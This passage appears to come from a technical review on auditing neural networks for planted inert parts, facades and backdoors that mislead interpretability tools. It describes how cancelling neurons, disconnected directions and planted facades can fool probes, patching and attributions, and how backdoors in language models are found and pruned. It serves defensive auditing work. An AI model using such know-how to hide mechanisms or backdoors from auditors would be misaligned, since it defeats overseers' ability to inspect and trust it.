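A part's overall interaction does not identify its partner, so the auditor has to remove particular parts together to find how they are related. Three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had negative interactions, but hardly changed in importance when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers. Among the other heads, one rose in importance from 0.05 to 0.31, as a backup would, and another went from −0.36 to +0.24, which resembles the behavior of a counterweight.

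### Searching for sets of parts

A network with n parts has 2^n possible sets to remove. With 20 parts, there are about a million sets, which a computer can test on a small model. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, there are about 2 × 10^43. Testing every pair of heads takes 10,296 ablations and testing every triple takes 487,344, but these tests can miss larger groups.

Most practical searches delete parts one at a time and keep each deletion that leaves the outputs within tolerance. Hadad and colleagues show how this can fail, using a network that combines its parts by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network's output always equals the input x2. Suppose three parts remain, with the values x2, x1 and x1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is correct. Removing any single part makes it wrong, so the search stops, even though removing both copies of x1 would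 leave a correct network with one part.

One pass of this search needs n checks, and repeating it until no more parts can be removed needs up to about n². The result is reliable if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts back to an adequate network never makes it inadequate. Cancelling pairs break this condition, because adding back only one member of a pair makes the network inadequate.

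Hadad and colleagues restore the rule with a stricter test, in which the removed parts may take any combination of the values they can reach. Under this test, their search leaves no set of parts that could still be removed. But two neurons that normally cancel no longer do so when their values come from different inputs, so the test would treat the pair as necessary. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out dummy neurons that cancel each other.

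Another method searches for small sets of parts whose removal breaks the network. Any adequate version of the network must keep at least one part from each set, so a solver can calculate the minimum size of such a version. The method finds pairs of parts that back each other up, which removing one part at a time misses. Hadad and colleagues searched only for sets of up to three parts, and the method assumes a monotonic test.

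*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search for a smallest adequate sub-network are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of these versions in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, so better software is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Limiting the number of layers does not generally help, and many versions are also hard to approximate efficiently. However, by deleting parts in a fixed order and repeatedly halving the range, an auditor can quickly find one part whose loss breaks the output. This takes about 10 checks for 1,024 parts, but the remaining network may still contain any number of surplus parts.

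These are worst-case results for simple layered networks, and a planted part may be much easier to find. Even so, they mean that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a network contains no inert set.

It is also hard to confirm that even a single deletion leaves the outputs unchanged on every input. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied removing input features rather than internal parts. One counterexample shows that a deletion is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm every safe one. A digit classifier that read 16 image blocks needed 11 of them to preserve its answers on 510 test images, but 15 to preserve them on every image its input format allowed.

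### A facade spread over many units

Single ablations can miss a facade for the same reason that screening single channels can. Removing any one of the facade's 256 channels may change both the outputs and the attribution very little. Testing every set of 256 channels is impossible, because the merged model has 1,024 channels and therefore more than 10^248 such sets.

A feasible approach is to rank the channels by the ratio of their share of the diagnostic to their effect on the output, remove them cumulatively in that order, and record the outputs and the diagnostic at each step. This takes at most 1,024 steps. If the ranking is good, the attribution will return to normal while most predictions stay the same.

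The auditor should keep removing channels even after the outputs change. A facade gives nearly equal scores to every answer because its channels were trained to work together, and a partly removed facade may not. The outputs could get worse partway through and recover once the last channel is gone. A better approach is to remove whole groups of channels that are active together or that exchange information mainly with each other. Wang and colleagues did not test either approach on their facade.

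Joint removal is also needed to avoid wrongly classifying parts as dispensable. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and compared each part's importance with the size of the loss gradient on its weights. Ye uses the term "Gradient Bloats" for parts that had large gradients but seemed dispensable. Removing one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a network's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points.

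Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual removals predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss from removing a single part. The networks had between three and four such heads each, so the individual losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss is closer to four times that sum. The results also varied widely. In one network, removing bloats one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing them all reduced it from 73% to zero. A screen followed by single ablations would have flagged these parts as a likely facade, although the network could not sort without them.

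## Testing directions and pieces of weight matrices

An inert part can be a direction in activation space rather than a whole unit, head or layer. Such a direction combines many units, each of which also contributes to the model's outputs, so an auditor who removes whole units would never isolate it. An inert part can also be one piece of a weight matrix whose other pieces the model needs.

### Directions that the next layer ignores

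Most layers of a language model contain an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. In GPT-2 small, the MLP expands a token's 768 activations into 3,072 hidden units, then multiplies the hidden activations h by an output matrix W_out to get 768 numbers. The rest of the model receives only this product. If a direction v satisfies W_out·v = 0, adding any amount of v to h leaves the product unchanged, so v is disconnected. All such directions make up the null space of W_out.

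A matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs can pass on at most 768 independent directions. As Makelov and colleagues point out, at least 2,304 independent directions, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on anything downstream. Every model with this design has them, so they are not a sign of tampering. An auditor can calculate them from the weights alone, and the result holds for every input to the model.

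A probe on the hidden units can still use these directions. Makelov and colleagues argue, with some experimental support, that if a probe can read a property from the MLP's input, it can usually also read it from the ignored directions. An auditor can keep the probe from using them by training it on W_out·h instead of h.

Later layers may still ignore what the MLP adds to the residual stream, and an auditor can rarely tell from the weights whether they do. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that every later part of the model ignores. To find out whether the model uses a direction in the residual stream, an auditor has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

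### Probes that read unused information

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect a correlated property, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech. A very flexible probe can fit noise.

In several experiments, probes correctly detected a property in places where the model did not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the activations for the image regions containing the objects, but those activations had no influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations for the same regions did influence the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

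*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in two models that handle both images and text, using probes meant to tell spatial questions from logical ones. In Chameleon-7B, the probes succeeded throughout the first 16 layers, but changing the activations along the same direction had by far the largest effect in one early layer. In part of BAGEL, the probes succeeded only in certain layers, and changing the activations along a single direction had no effect in any of those layers.

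An erasure test checks whether the model uses what a probe reads. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the auditor replaces h with

h′ = h − (v·h)·v

and lets the model continue. If v is disconnected, the output cannot change. As with units, replacing v·h with its average is often safer than setting it to zero.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trace this test to amnesic probing, a 2021 method which showed that a probe's accuracy need not match a property's importance to the task. They add that, according to later researchers, a valid test must erase the property completely, because a model that stores it in two directions can still use one after losing the other. The test must also erase only that property, because removing unrelated information could change the output too.

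Tiwari and colleagues then tested a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler directions called features, to get 16,384 features. They ranked these once by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and once by how strongly the gradient linked it to the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 features, although chance would give about two.

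Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the shared features did. The probe-only features therefore contributed heavily to the diagnostic but had only a small effect on the model's answers.

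The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. An auditor should rely on the removals more than on the second ranking, because that ranking is based on gradients, which a facade could distort.

### How patching can create an effect

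Researchers also test a direction by patching it, which means giving it the value it has on another input. If h_A and h_B are the activations on inputs A and B, patching from A into B along v gives

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v

If the model then behaves as though B had A's property, v seems to carry that property. Makelov and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model does not use v. Suppose that

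v = (n + s)/√2

where n and s are perpendicular and have length 1. The direction n is disconnected. It takes different values on A and B, but W_out·n = 0. The direction s is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on A and B but would affect the output if it changed. The layer's output after patching is

W_out·h_patched = W_out·h_B + ½(n·h_A − n·h_B)·W_out·s

The disconnected direction determines the size of the change, and the dormant direction carries it to the output. Patching either one alone would not change the output.

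Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)  
y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The neuron h1 varies but has no effect on y, so it is disconnected. The neuron h2 is dormant because it is always zero, so all of the variation in y comes from h3. Suppose an auditor patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 would give the same output, even though h3 has not changed here.

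Cancelling groups of dummy neurons have the same structure. In a group of three, the direction (1, 1, 1) is disconnected, and the direction (2, −1, −1) is dormant because its value is always zero. The first neuron, (1, 0, 0), is one-third of the sum of these two directions, so patching or removing that neuron alone changes the output.

### The test on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real model, using GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task. They looked for a direction that records whether the correct name comes first or second, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired output. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They ran one search in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and another in the residual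 stream after that layer.

They then split each direction into two perpendicular components, one that later parts of the network read and one that those parts ignore. For the MLP, the ignored component lies in the null space of W_out. Every direction in the residual stream is read by something, so there they defined the ignored component as the one that the three name mover heads do not use when choosing where to attend. If the patch works only when it includes the ignored component, it probably depends on a dormant direction.

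The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. A figure above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average, and a negative figure means the correct name's lead grew.

| What they patched | Fall in the correct name's lead | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
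| Its read component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored component | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read component | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its ignored component | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Without the ignored component, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A successful patch in an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the MLP learned anything about the task.

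The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching one direction could make the model give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but removing the ignored component of that direction eliminated the effect. Patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

### Objections to calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept that such directions are common but see them as reflecting how networks spread information across neurons, not as illusions.

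They also argue that the split can reject a direction the network uses. In the three-neuron network, the true direction is (0, 0, 1), and its read component is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the read component moves the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

This objection depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the component to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect this rescaling to make the loss of effect worse, but in this network it restores the full output of 5. It does the same for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). A layer with one output reads only one direction, so both directions have the same read component. The split therefore cannot distinguish them in this tiny network, but it can be informative in an MLP with 768 outputs.

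Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the GPT-2 result. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that the correct name's lead can fall by a large percentage when its probability has hardly changed. If the probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead falls by about 50%. But GPT-2's average lead on this task is much larger, at about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three such parts together would reverse the prediction.

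Wu and colleagues also object to the experiment on facts because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply produce one memorized answer.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects cancel out. They consider this unlikely, partly because the result also appears with random weights. Their assumption is reasonable for ordinary training, but an auditor cannot rely on it because a developer can add cancelling groups on purpose.

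### Comparing a direction with the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing a trained direction with a patch of all the activations at the same place. This whole-state patch involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computes there.

Let Δ be the change in activations between two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to those activations. For small changes, patching a direction d of length 1 changes the output by (d·w)(d·Δ), while patching the whole state changes it by w·Δ. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole-state effect, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

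For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this second case.

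Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS in six language models with up to about a billion parameters. With its usual training objective, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although the whole-state patch had no significant effect in the same direction, even when they also patched a second part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead of maximizing its own. An auditor who trains directions to have an effect will therefore find an effect almost anywhere, including in places the model does not use.

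The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot show whether a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole-state patch. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole-state patch (140.7% versus 123.6%), although they had other evidence that the model uses it. The auditor should therefore also split the direction into its read and ignored components.

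### Breaking weight matrices into pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations. The most developed version in 2026 is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a small language model. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ + R

Each term u_c·v_cᵀ is a rank-one piece of the weight matrix. It takes the dot product of the activations x with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. Training keeps the remainder R small. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, and the pieces need not line up with individual units or attention heads.

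A second network estimates each piece's causal importance g_c for every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay. If the importance is 0, it should be possible to remove the piece, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To test these estimates, VPD runs the model with altered weights

W′ = Σ_c m_c·u_c·v_cᵀ + m_R·R

where each m_c can take any value from g_c to 1, and m_R any value from 0 to 1. Training reduces the KL divergence between the altered and original outputs while keeping as few pieces important as possible. There are too many combinations to test them all, so VPD tries some at random and uses gradients to search for those that do the most damage.

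Bushnaq and colleagues argue that removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be too weak a test, because a decomposition could pass it by having a separate piece for each training example, designed to give the right output for that example alone. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. The stricter test rules it out by trying other combinations of pieces, in which these pieces would interfere with one another. Like the strict test that Hadad and colleagues use, that test also treats two pieces that cancel each other as important.

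### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and broke its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of these had appreciable importance on average, and the model needed about 205 of them for each token.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduced the model when the remainder was left out. Perplexity is calculated from the loss Bushnaq and colleagues report. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it performed as well as the pieces.

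| Pieces in use | Loss | Perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 17.1 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8.0% |

The important pieces therefore account for most of what the model does, but the others together still affect its output, since removing them raises perplexity by about a quarter.

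Combinations chosen to do damage had a much larger effect. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, even though the search could reduce only pieces that VPD had marked as at least partly unimportant. A low importance score is therefore a good reason to test a piece, but it does not prove that the piece is inert.

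Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but doubt that it should withstand every possible combination of removals. A thorough search can find combinations in which tiny, random effects add up across many pieces that the model hardly uses. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should only have to withstand removals that a user might realistically make, though an auditor who suspects tampering may need a stricter standard.

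### Active pieces and important pieces

Causal importance describes a piece's effect on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues also measure how strongly a piece responds inside its own layer:

a_c = ‖u_c‖·(v_c·x)

A piece can be highly active by this measure and still have low importance, for instance because a later layer suppresses its effect. A probe or activation statistic at the piece's own layer would detect the piece, although the output hardly depends on it. High activation with low importance is therefore the same warning sign as a large diagnostic share with a small output effect.

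Ordinary models also have many such pieces, because they represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, and an input partly activates pieces unrelated to it. As with rogue dimensions, an auditor would need a clean model for comparison. The auditor should also examine the pieces with almost no importance on any input, which researchers studying normal behaviour have little reason to look at. An inert part could also end up in the remainder, so the auditor should examine that too.

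No one has published a test of VPD on a planted part. In *SVD and VPD*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude suggests using VPD to locate a behaviour that training has added to a model, but such a behaviour changes the model's outputs.

VPD should in principle be able to detect cancelling groups. A single piece of the matrix that feeds a basic group could represent the neurons' shared incoming weights. Reducing that piece would change all their activations equally, so their contributions would still cancel, and VPD could mark the piece as active but unimportant. If VPD gave each neuron a separate piece, it would mark every piece as important and miss the group.

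Researchers disagree about whether VPD is ready for larger models. Its developers call it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that in larger models the pieces are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. A participant in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expects the method to have trouble separating mechanisms that are active on every token of every prompt. A facade processes every token, so VPD might have trouble separating it from the parts of the model that are always in use.

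## Pruning and measuring again

Ablation works best when the auditor already suspects a particular part of the model, but pruning doesn't require this. The auditor deletes the least important parts a few at a time and repeats the diagnostic after each step. A part that contributes little to the outputs should be among the first deleted. If it was distorting the diagnostic, deleting it should sharply change the diagnostic's result while the outputs stay the same.

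### Running the test

The auditor chooses an importance score, fixes a tolerance for the outputs, and then repeats four steps:

1. Score every remaining part on a set of test inputs.
2. Delete the parts with the lowest scores, for example 2% of the original number.
3. Measure the outputs and the diagnostic again.
4. Stop if the outputs are well outside the tolerance.

The 2% figure comes from *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), in which Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues pruned image classifiers. They found that a part's importance changes as other parts are removed, and that scoring the parts only once, at the start, gave clearly worse results.

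If the score ranks the channels of Wang and colleagues' facade lowest, pruning a quarter of the merged model's channels should stop the first word from dominating the attribution while leaving nearly all predictions unchanged. If the outputs deteriorate before the diagnostic changes, the test is inconclusive, because the score may have ranked the misleading part too high. As with cumulative ablation, the auditor should continue for some steps past the tolerance in case the outputs recover.

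### Four importance scores

The simplest score is the size of a weight, |w|, which ignores the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose a unit computes 1·x1 + 2·x2, where x1 is usually near 100 and x2 near 1. The first term contributes about 100 and the second about 2, but pruning by size deletes the first.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, correct this with a score called Wanda:

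S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values that input j takes over a sample of text. Wanda compares only weights that lead to the same output. Deleting half the weights of LLaMA-7B by size lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9%, while deleting half by Wanda score lowered it to 54.2%. In LLaMA-65B, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 62.7% with size and to 66.7% with Wanda. A better score therefore lets an auditor delete more of the model before the outputs change, and large models seem to allow more deletion.

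The most direct score is the measured change in the loss when a weight becomes zero:

ΔL_j = L(w) − L(w with w_j = 0)

Removing a neuron sometimes lowers the loss. Molchanov and colleagues therefore square the change in loss, so that a neuron counts as important whether its removal helps or harms the model. An auditor can instead use KL divergence, which is never negative.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) point out in *SNIP* that measuring every weight this way takes one run of the data per weight, plus one for the intact network. That is usually millions of runs. Measuring larger parts takes fewer runs because there are fewer of them. Scoring the 1,024 channels of the merged model takes 1,025 runs, though deleting 20 channels at a time and recomputing the scores after each deletion until no channels remain would take about 27,000.

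To avoid this computation, Lee and colleagues multiply each weight by a factor c_j, which is normally 1, and use the slope of the loss with respect to c_j. One forward and one backward pass give this slope for every weight. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the score as |w_j · ∂L/∂w_j|. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), methods that rank parts by loss change usually rely on such an approximation.

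### How a steep term misleads the scores

The earlier function f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2) has three weights. The table gives their scores at the input (1, 1), computed with f in place of the loss.

| Weight | Size | Weight times input | Gradient score | Measured change in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 5.62 | 0.008 |

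The weight 1000 ranks above the weight 3 on every score except the measured change, even though setting the 1000 to zero barely changes f. The gradient score fails because it uses the slope at the current weight to estimate the effect of removing the weight entirely. Even for a 1% reduction, the estimated change is 0.056, but the sine term can never change f by more than 0.02.

An auditor who deleted single weights would still get the right result here, because all four scores rank 0.01 lowest and deleting it removes the whole sine term. The error matters when the auditor deletes larger parts, such as channels or heads. If the auditor treated each term of f as a part, the sine term would have a total gradient score of 5.63 and 3·x1 would have 3, so the auditor would delete 3·x1 first and keep the sine term, which distorts the gradient.

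The result also depends on where the auditor takes the gradient. Multiplying the finished sine term by c gives a slope of 0.008, which is exactly the effect of deleting the term. Multiplying 1000·x2 by c, before the sine, gives a slope of 5.62. A gradient score for a facade's combined output could therefore be accurate while scores for the channels inside it could be badly inflated, and the auditor doesn't know in advance where that output is. Position also matters in ordinary networks. When Molchanov and colleagues moved the multiplier in a ResNet-18 from after a normalization layer to before it, the rank correlation between the gradient score and the measured change fell from 0.92 to 0.30.

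With the multiplier in the better position, gradient scores work very well in ordinary networks. Across three large image classifiers, their rank correlation with the measured change was between 0.93 and 0.999, compared with 0.30 to 0.81 for weight size. These figures are weak evidence of how well the scores would work in a network containing a part that someone trained to have steep slopes. The same caution applies to newer scores for language models, such as the one in *Wanda++* (2025), which use gradients as well as weights and activations.

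A reasonable compromise is to use a score that takes little compute for most of the model and to measure the change directly for any part that accounts for a large share of the diagnostic. A mismatch between a high gradient score and almost no measured effect is enough reason to examine a part, although Ye found such parts in untampered networks that sort numbers.

### Size-based pruning and dummy neurons

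Yan and colleagues' repair step, Max-First, directly tests pruning by size because it deletes the neurons with the smallest average weights. It usually failed to restore the watermark, even when they had added fewer than 5% extra neurons. In an image-captioning network, for example, Max-First left 56.95% of the message's bits wrong after they had added cancelling groups and 52.60% wrong after they had split neurons, which is no better than guessing.

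The small network from the introduction shows why. Its two working neurons, h1 and h2, have weights with an average size of 1.5, while each of the three dummy neurons in the cancelling group described earlier has an average of 2. To bring the layer back to two neurons, Max-First would delete both working neurons and one dummy neuron, and the two remaining dummy neurons would no longer cancel.

Neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero are easier targets, but Max-First did not fully undo their effect either. In the DeepJudge test for copied models, a copy with such neurons still had a distance of 3.82 after the repair, above the threshold of 1.79.

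Wanda would not solve the problem, because cancelling neurons can have large activations as well as large weights. As with ablation, the auditor has to score the members of a cancelling group together.

### Pruning against backdoors

Most of the evidence on pruning as a security test comes from studies of backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses in a photograph. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, noticed that some neurons respond to the trigger but barely activate on normal inputs. They ran normal inputs through three networks with backdoors, deleted neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active on average, and stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

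The deletions affected the network in three stages, a pattern that an auditor would look for. The first deletions changed nothing, because neither normal inputs nor the trigger activated those neurons. The next ones disabled the backdoor without reducing accuracy, and the last ones reduced accuracy. The backdoor's success rate fell sharply after the researchers removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The table shows how often the trigger worked after each treatment.

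| Network | Untreated | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 43.5% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 35% | 28.8% |

Unlike an inert part, a backdoor changes the outputs whenever its trigger is present. Someone defending against a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, so they can't see when the backdoor stops working and have to rely on accuracy alone. An auditor looking for inert parts has an easier task in this respect, because they can repeat the diagnostic after every deletion and see exactly when it changes.

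Choosing what to delete is harder. Pruning by activation should quickly remove Geirhos and colleagues' silent units, which are always zero on photographs. In their fooling circuit, it should remove unit B, which carries the doughnut signal and is zero on nearly every photograph, so the false visualization should disappear. But a facade processes every input, so its channels may be as active as any others. The 4% limit is also too loose for a facade that changes only about 1% of predictions.

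Liu and colleagues' method remains a standard comparison. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses it with the same 4% limit. Later methods choose parts differently, with mixed results. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) pruned attention heads in BERT, starting with those whose weights had the smallest loss gradients. They stopped before accuracy fell below 85%, then fine-tuned the model. With a trigger based on sentence structure, the model labelled 31.7% of negative reviews positive, compared with 41.7% after fine-tuning alone, and accuracy stayed near 92%. With a trigger based on writing style, the share was 30.3%, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning did better, at 28.2%.

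Chapagain and colleagues use the gradient as the score, without multiplying it by the weight. For the function above, this happens to give the right order, with 0.0056 for the weight 1000 and 1 for the weight 3. But the score depends on the units of the input. If x2 were expressed in units a thousand times smaller, the input would be 1000 and the weight 1. The function would be the same, but the gradient for that weight would rise to 5.62.

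The strongest recent result comes from a more targeted method, which Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They first search for a short string of tokens that makes a language model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They then look for the neurons whose activations differ most when the string is present, and weaken or delete them. Across six models, this reduced the success of backdoors by more than 95% while changing only 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

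An inert part has no trigger that would reveal it through the outputs, so an auditor cannot copy the first step of looking for neurons that respond to one. The closest substitute is to find the neurons that contribute most to the suspicious measurement and delete them, starting with those that affect the outputs least.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Wang and colleagues suggest two other ways to remove a facade: fine-tuning the suspect model and distillation, which trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the suspect model's outputs. With either method, as with pruning, an auditor can check whether the diagnostic changes while the outputs stay close to the originals.

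Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor that is dormant on clean data survives fine-tuning on that data, because gradient descent updates only neurons that at least one training input activates. The silent units in an image model would survive fine-tuning on photographs for the same reason. A facade is active, but it hardly affects the task loss, so fine-tuning may do little to flatten its slopes.

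Fine-tuning would change a cancelling group but not delete it. The group's neurons have equal activations, so a step of plain gradient descent adds the same amount to each of their weights leading to a given output. Those weights then no longer add up to zero, and the group starts to affect the output. An auditor who fine-tuned before searching for inert parts could therefore miss it.

Distillation avoids these problems if the student starts from random weights. The student learns only from outputs, which dummy neurons don't change, so it cannot inherit those neurons. A student of f would learn the term 3·x1 long before it needed to copy a wave with a height of 0.01. The student's gradients may help show which inputs matter, but its neurons and probe readings describe the student, which is a different network from the model under audit.

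A student that starts from the suspect model's own weights may keep the misleading part. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses this kind of distillation for image classifiers, but also trains the copy to match the original's outputs even when random or average values replace the unimportant regions of an image. The method searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. Bhalla and colleagues report that the resulting attributions stayed fairly stable on models trained to have misleading gradients. Those models had no separate facade, so the result is only indirect evidence about models that have one.

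No published experiment appears to have pruned, fine-tuned or distilled a model containing a facade and then measured its attributions again.

### Comparing with a clean model

Wang and colleagues object that fine-tuning or distillation changes the underlying model. If the explanation changes afterwards, the auditor cannot tell whether a manipulation was removed or the new model just works differently. Pruning raises the same problem. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) pruned ordinary traffic-sign classifiers and found that their attribution maps concentrated on fewer pixels and reflected the classifiers' decisions more accurately. Nobody had tampered with these models, so some change in the diagnostic after pruning is normal.

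To check for this, the auditor can put a clean model through the same treatment, with the same data, number of steps and importance score. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the share of reviews in which the first word ranks highest falls from 99.5% to 12% in the suspect model and rises from 8.3% to 10% in the clean one. The treatment changed the clean model by less than 2 points, so it alone is unlikely to explain the suspect model's fall of 87.5 points. If both models changed by similar amounts, the auditor would have no evidence of a planted part. As with screening, the best comparison is a trusted earlier copy of the suspect model.

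When no clean model is available, the auditor can delete the same number of randomly chosen parts from the suspect model. If the diagnostic changes sharply only after the ranked deletions, this suggests that particular parts were responsible, but not that someone planted them.

An auditor who has a clean model can also check whether the test can detect a facade, by adding a known one to the clean model and pruning the modified model. If pruning doesn't return the attribution to normal there, an unchanged attribution in the suspect model is no evidence that it lacks a facade.

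## Checking functional equivalence and reducing a network to a canonical form

Ablation and pruning show how the outputs change on the auditor's own test inputs. Functional equivalence is stronger, since it requires two networks to give the same output on every input. The auditor must therefore check whether the network computes the same function without the suspect part. Running both versions on many inputs gives evidence, and a solver can sometimes prove that they agree. For some parts, the auditor can skip both steps and tell from the weights alone that the part contributes nothing.

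### Testing on sampled inputs

The auditor first decides what counts as a disagreement, such as a different top class or a KL divergence above the tolerance. Suppose the two versions disagree on a share p of all inputs. If the auditor draws n inputs independently, the chance of finding no disagreement is

(1 − p)^n

If two networks disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of finding no disagreement in n independently sampled inputs is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. An auditor who finds no disagreement in n inputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n. For 3,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1%.

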